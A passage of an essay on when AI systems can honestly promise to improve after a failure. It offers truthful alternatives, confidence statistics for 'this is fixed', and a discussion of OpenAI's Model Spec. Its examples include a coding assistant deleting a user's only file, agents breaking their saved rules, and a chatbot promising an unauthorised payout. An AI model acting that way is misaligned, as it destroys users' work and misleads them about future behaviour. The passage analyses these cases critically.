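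An agent that saves a rule, expects to follow it and then doesn't would be making an honest mistake, if it has expectations at all. A developer that has measured how often its agents ignore their rules has a much weaker excuse.

### How such a promise could be honest

The case for an honest promise is strongest when a system can't promise to do better until something has improved. When a user corrects the system, its software saves the correction, adds a program that checks the system's work against it, and runs some test cases. The software allows the promise only if the results are better than before. The company has approved this arrangement and will answer to the user if the promise fails.

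A promise like this doesn't need a guarantee, and neither does the courier firm's. The company believes it, has evidence for it, and can answer Beddor's question about how it knows. The system may even have one advantage over a person. A person's promise makes the act more likely only if she remembers it and still cares about it next week, but the system can't make the promise until it has saved the rule and set up the check.

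If the machine has no intentions, the honesty of its promise may well belong entirely to the company. The user still loses nothing, because somebody meant the promise and had good grounds for it. Anyone who thinks that only the machine's own sincerity counts must conclude that a machine without intentions cannot promise honestly, however reliable it becomes. That conclusion would follow from the machine's lack of intentions, not from the uncertainty of its performance.

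The original argument supports a narrower conclusion that makes no claim about a machine's mind. Nobody should promise an improvement, or have a machine promise one, without good grounds for expecting it. After a failure, good grounds are a lasting change or measurements showing that the failure has become rarer. The scripted robots had no such grounds for their promises, and a chatbot has none when it makes a promise about a later conversation in which it won't remember this one. The people responsible for these machines shouldn't have them make such promises, even though the machines may not be lying.

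The more the hearer stands to lose, the better the grounds for a promise need to be. Liberman thinks it may not matter much if your running partner drops out of a marathon, but it matters a lot more if your business partner misses the deadline for essential paperwork. A robot that gets one box in a hundred wrong can reasonably promise to get the next one right, since a mistake means losing a point and a little time. The same odds would be a poor basis for an agent's promise not to delete a company's database.

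## What a system can truthfully say after a failure

A machine that has no grounds for promising to improve can usually say something else that is true and useful. One example is the warehouse robot that gets three boxes in ten wrong. Another is a coding assistant that was asked to tidy a project folder and deleted the only copy of a file of notes. The table gives six things that each machine might say instead of "I'll do better next time", with invented details.

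| What the machine offers | The warehouse robot | The coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the future | "That was the wrong box." | "I deleted notes.txt. There was no copy, so I can't restore it." |
| A report of a change | "A technician recalibrated my camera this morning." | "I've added a rule to this project's instruction file: ask before deleting." |
| A promise of conduct | "I'll read each serial number twice." | "I will ask before deleting." |
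| A conditional promise | "If my two readings differ, I'll leave the box for you to check." | "If a file has no other copy, I'll make one before I delete it." |
| An estimate of the remaining errors | "Since the repair, I've picked 4 wrong boxes in 400." | "In the developer's tests, I deleted a file by mistake in 1 task in 500." |
| A commitment by the operator | "The company that runs me will refund any order I get wrong." | "The company that runs me keeps a copy of everything I delete for 30 days." |

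### What each wording requires

The easiest way for a system to stay truthful is to describe the failure correctly and say nothing about the future. The user can check the description on the spot, for example by comparing two serial numbers or looking in a folder, but has only the machine's record as a guide to what it will do next. Silence can still mislead, because someone who has just spent ten minutes telling a chatbot why it should never delete notes will probably assume that the lesson will last. A chatbot that has no memory between conversations should add that it won't remember this one, which it can say with near certainty.

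A report of a change is true if somebody made the change. Saying who made it tells the user whom to ask. The coding assistant's user can open the instruction file and read the new rule, while the warehouse participant would have to ask the technician or see the maintenance log. Unlike a plain promise, the report includes no claim that the change will work. Listeners tend to assume it will anyway, as people did when they read about a model update that never happened. So a true report can also mislead, for instance if the camera was never the reason for the wrong boxes. Adding "We haven't tested yet whether that was the cause" would correct the impression.

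A promise of conduct commits the machine to an action, whatever the result. Harland and colleagues illustrate the parts of an apology with Taylor, a waiter who was looking at his phone when he spilled coffee on a customer's book. Taylor promises to keep his phone away, which he can do by deciding to, and the customer can see whether he does. "I will ask before deleting" is the same sort of promise, but a language model may decide to do this and still act differently later, so the system needs a confirmation step that holds every deletion until the user approves it. The user can test the step by asking the assistant to delete an unimportant file.

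The confirmation step also has to cover everything the user would call deleting. An assistant can destroy a file by running a delete command, by saving an empty file over it, or by running a script that clears the folder. If the step covers only delete commands, the accurate promise is "Your editor will ask you before I run a delete command." Without a confirmation step, "I will ask" is only a prediction, and agents often break their written rules.

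A promise about conduct does not guarantee a result, and it gives the user some work. The assistant can ask before every deletion, and the user can still approve the wrong one. The robot can read each serial number twice and misread it the same way both times.

The conditional promises partly address that problem. The robot's promise depends on it detecting when its readings differ, which the user can test by smudging a label. But the promise doesn't help when both readings are wrong in the same way. The assistant's promise may be more valuable because it limits the damage even if the assistant keeps choosing the wrong files, though it depends on the assistant correctly determining whether another copy exists.

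An estimate of how often a system will still fail has to be based on a count that includes every failure on tasks like the ones the user will set. Usually only the company can check the estimate, since a single user would need to see hundreds of tasks to tell a 1% error rate from a 3% one. An estimate is also less comforting than a promise, and whoever gives it owes the user nothing if the next task goes wrong. But it helps the user decide how carefully to check the machine's work, which a promise to do better does not.

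The operator's commitment is true only if the company has authorised it and can carry it out. The chatbot in Hangzhou that offered 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer had no such authority. A user can check a real commitment against the company's published terms, and has someone to complain to if the company breaks it. In most respects such a commitment is worth more than the plain promise. But it doesn't imply that failures will become rarer, and a company might find it cheaper to keep paying refunds than to repair the robot.

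A machine can combine several of these. The coding assistant might say: "I deleted notes.txt and can't restore it. I've turned on a setting that makes your editor ask you before I run a delete command. It won't catch a script that deletes files. I won't remember this conversation, but the setting will stay on until you change it." That is much longer than "I'll do better next time", and some users won't read to the end, so it has to mention the lost file first.

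### How much evidence "this is fixed" needs

An engineer who has repaired a robot may want it to say "this is fixed". A run of successful tests can show that the robot's error rate is probably below some limit, but no test can show that it will never fail again.

If the robot still got 10% of boxes wrong, it would get 28 in a row right 5.2% of the time and 29 in a row right 4.7% of the time. By convention, statisticians treat a result as strong evidence against a claim if it would happen less than 5% of the time when the claim was true. After 29 boxes without an error, the engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 10%.

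By the same reasoning, after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the error rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation slightly overstates the limit, giving 10.3% for 29 trials when the exact figure is 9.8%.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one fails | Chance that a machine that fails 1 time in 200 gets through with no failures |
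|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate under 10% | 29 | 46 | 86% |
| Error rate under 5% | 59 | 93 | 74% |
| Error rate under 1% | 299 | 473 | 22% |

The last column shows the drawback of strict claims. A machine that fails once in 200 tries on average has an error rate under 1%, but it would probably fail at least once in 299 trials. The engineer would then have to plan a longer test or make a weaker claim.

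A single success after a promise shows very little. With one success in one trial, the upper limit on the error rate is 95%. If someone thinks the robot is equally likely to still get 30% of boxes wrong or to have been repaired and now get only 3% wrong, one correct box should raise the probability they give to a repair from 50% to 58%.

Showing that the robot has improved takes less evidence than showing that it is fixed. If its old error rate is known to be 30%, nine correct boxes in a row are enough, because an unrepaired robot would manage that only 4% of the time. If the only record of its old performance is three errors in its last ten boxes, the usual test for comparing two small samples (Fisher's exact test, looking only for improvement) requires 16 correct boxes in a row.

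These calculations depend on some assumptions that are easy to break:

- Every trial has the same chance of failure, and one result doesn't affect the next. Twenty-nine repeats of one request to a coding assistant show how it handles that request, and 29 different requests show much more.
- The trials resemble the tasks to come. If the robot's fault is that it reads 8 as 3, then 29 boxes with no 8 on the label are no evidence of a repair.
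- Someone notices every failure. A test that records only the user's complaints will miss files that nobody has looked for yet.
- The engineer reports every test. A robot with a 10% error rate has about a 5% chance of getting 29 boxes right in a row. But if the engineer runs 20 such tests, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them will be clean.
- Nothing changes after the test. A new version of the model needs a new test.

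The fourth assumption matters for software that allows a promise only after the system passes a test. If the software keeps adjusting the system and running the same test until it passes, some systems will pass by luck. A final test on new tasks, with the result counted whether the system passes or fails, would avoid this.

Counting successes is impractical for rare failures. Suppose the coding assistant deletes a file by mistake in 1 task in 500. Even with no repair, it would have an 89% chance of completing 59 tasks without a mistaken deletion. To show that a repair had lowered the rate, the developer would need nearly 1,500 tasks without a mistaken deletion. The developer could much more easily set tasks that tempt the assistant to delete something, or add a confirmation step and test whether the assistant can get past it. For rare and serious failures, "I can't delete a file until you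 approve it" is therefore easier to support than "I hardly ever delete the wrong file."

### What OpenAI asks of its models

In its Model Spec, a published set of rules for its models, OpenAI (2025) tells them not to mislead users by saying something untrue or withholding something that would materially change a user's understanding. It also tells them to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". By this standard, a chatbot that knows it has no memory shouldn't let a user believe that a correction will carry over to the next conversation.

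Under OpenAI's brief rules for mistakes, a model should acknowledge a significant error immediately, then correct course or ask for guidance. In one example, a model catches its own algebra mistake, solves the problem again and apologises, but doesn't mention next time. For files, OpenAI puts more emphasis on preventing the damage. It lists deleting files among the side effects that models should minimise, and suggests backups and trial runs before any irreversible step. An assistant that followed this advice would have had a copy of notes.txt. OpenAI also warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything.

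In one of OpenAI's examples, a frustrated user no longer wants to hear both sides of an argument, and the model agrees to take the user's perspective "from here on out in this conversation". It adds that the user can ask for the same in future conversations. The promise covers only the conversation that contains the request. OpenAI notes that very long ChatGPT conversations lose some of their earlier text and that users may not realise it, so the model could still break the promise.

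OpenAI wants models to express uncertainty about predictions when it would or should affect what the user does, especially when a mistake would be serious. It tells them to use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. This rule covers a model's own uncertainty, so it doesn't forbid the robot's "4 wrong boxes in 400" or the assistant's "1 task in 500", which are test results. The rule is sensible for a model that would otherwise invent a number, and a developer that has measured the error rate can instruct the model to quote it.

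OpenAI also forbids its models to tell white lies, including those meant to make someone feel better. In its example, a user who has cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, and a model that answers "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" breaks the rule. An empty promise to improve is similar, since it also reassures the user about the future without any basis. It may be worse, because the user has good reason to think that a system knows more about its own future behavior than about another person's.

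A developer building on OpenAI's models can override the honesty rule with an explicit instruction. So a shop could tell its chatbot to promise improvement after every complaint, though OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies.

The rules are also aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect them. Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, a post about tests of how well models follow the rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that people need clearer expectations of how AI systems are "intended to behave". The Model Spec is therefore a statement of intention, which the company can revise without asking anyone. OpenAI has revised it since the October 2025 version described here. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added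 a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

### Is the plain promise only a courtesy?

Someone might object that this takes a polite phrase too seriously. A shop assistant who says "See you soon" isn't predicting anything, and no customer thinks so. Harland and colleagues list relieving social friction and showing politeness among the functions of apologies. On this view, "I'll do better next time" is just what a decent speaker says after a mistake, and everyone knows it means little from a machine.

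OpenAI's rules allow a model to use courtesies, such as answering "how are you?" naturally or replying "talk to you soon!" when a user signs off, without knowing whether the user will return. A useful test for telling such phrases from white lies is whether anyone would act differently if they believed them. Nobody changes their plans because a chatbot said "talk to you soon". But a warehouse worker who believes that a robot will do better has a reason to check fewer serial numbers, and a programmer who believes the same of an AI assistant has a reason to stop making backups.

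Some evidence fits the objection that people hear a system's promise to do better as a courtesy. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, the plain promise did no better than silence, as one would expect if people heard it that way. The ground vehicles' promise raised ratings of care but not of skill, which is roughly what good manners do for a person. The usual reply to the objection is that trust measurably responds to wording, but the message that raised trust in the experiment was a false report of a model update, which nobody would call a courtesy.

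Other results are harder to explain as politeness. In the virtual fire, people treated the guide robot's "this time" promise as a reason to rely on it in an emergency. Even some of Pareek and colleagues' participants took the plain promise literally, including one who said it had given "a form of reassurance". With 30 people hearing the promise in each of the two tasks, the average effect could easily have been zero even if some believed the promise and others dismissed it.

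So the objection is right that some listeners, perhaps most when the promise is as vague as "better", hear it as a courtesy. But a designer can't tell in advance which listeners will take it literally, and it could harm those who do. The others would lose almost nothing if the machine said "I'm sorry, that was the wrong box" instead, which is just as polite and doesn't give anyone a reason to stop checking.
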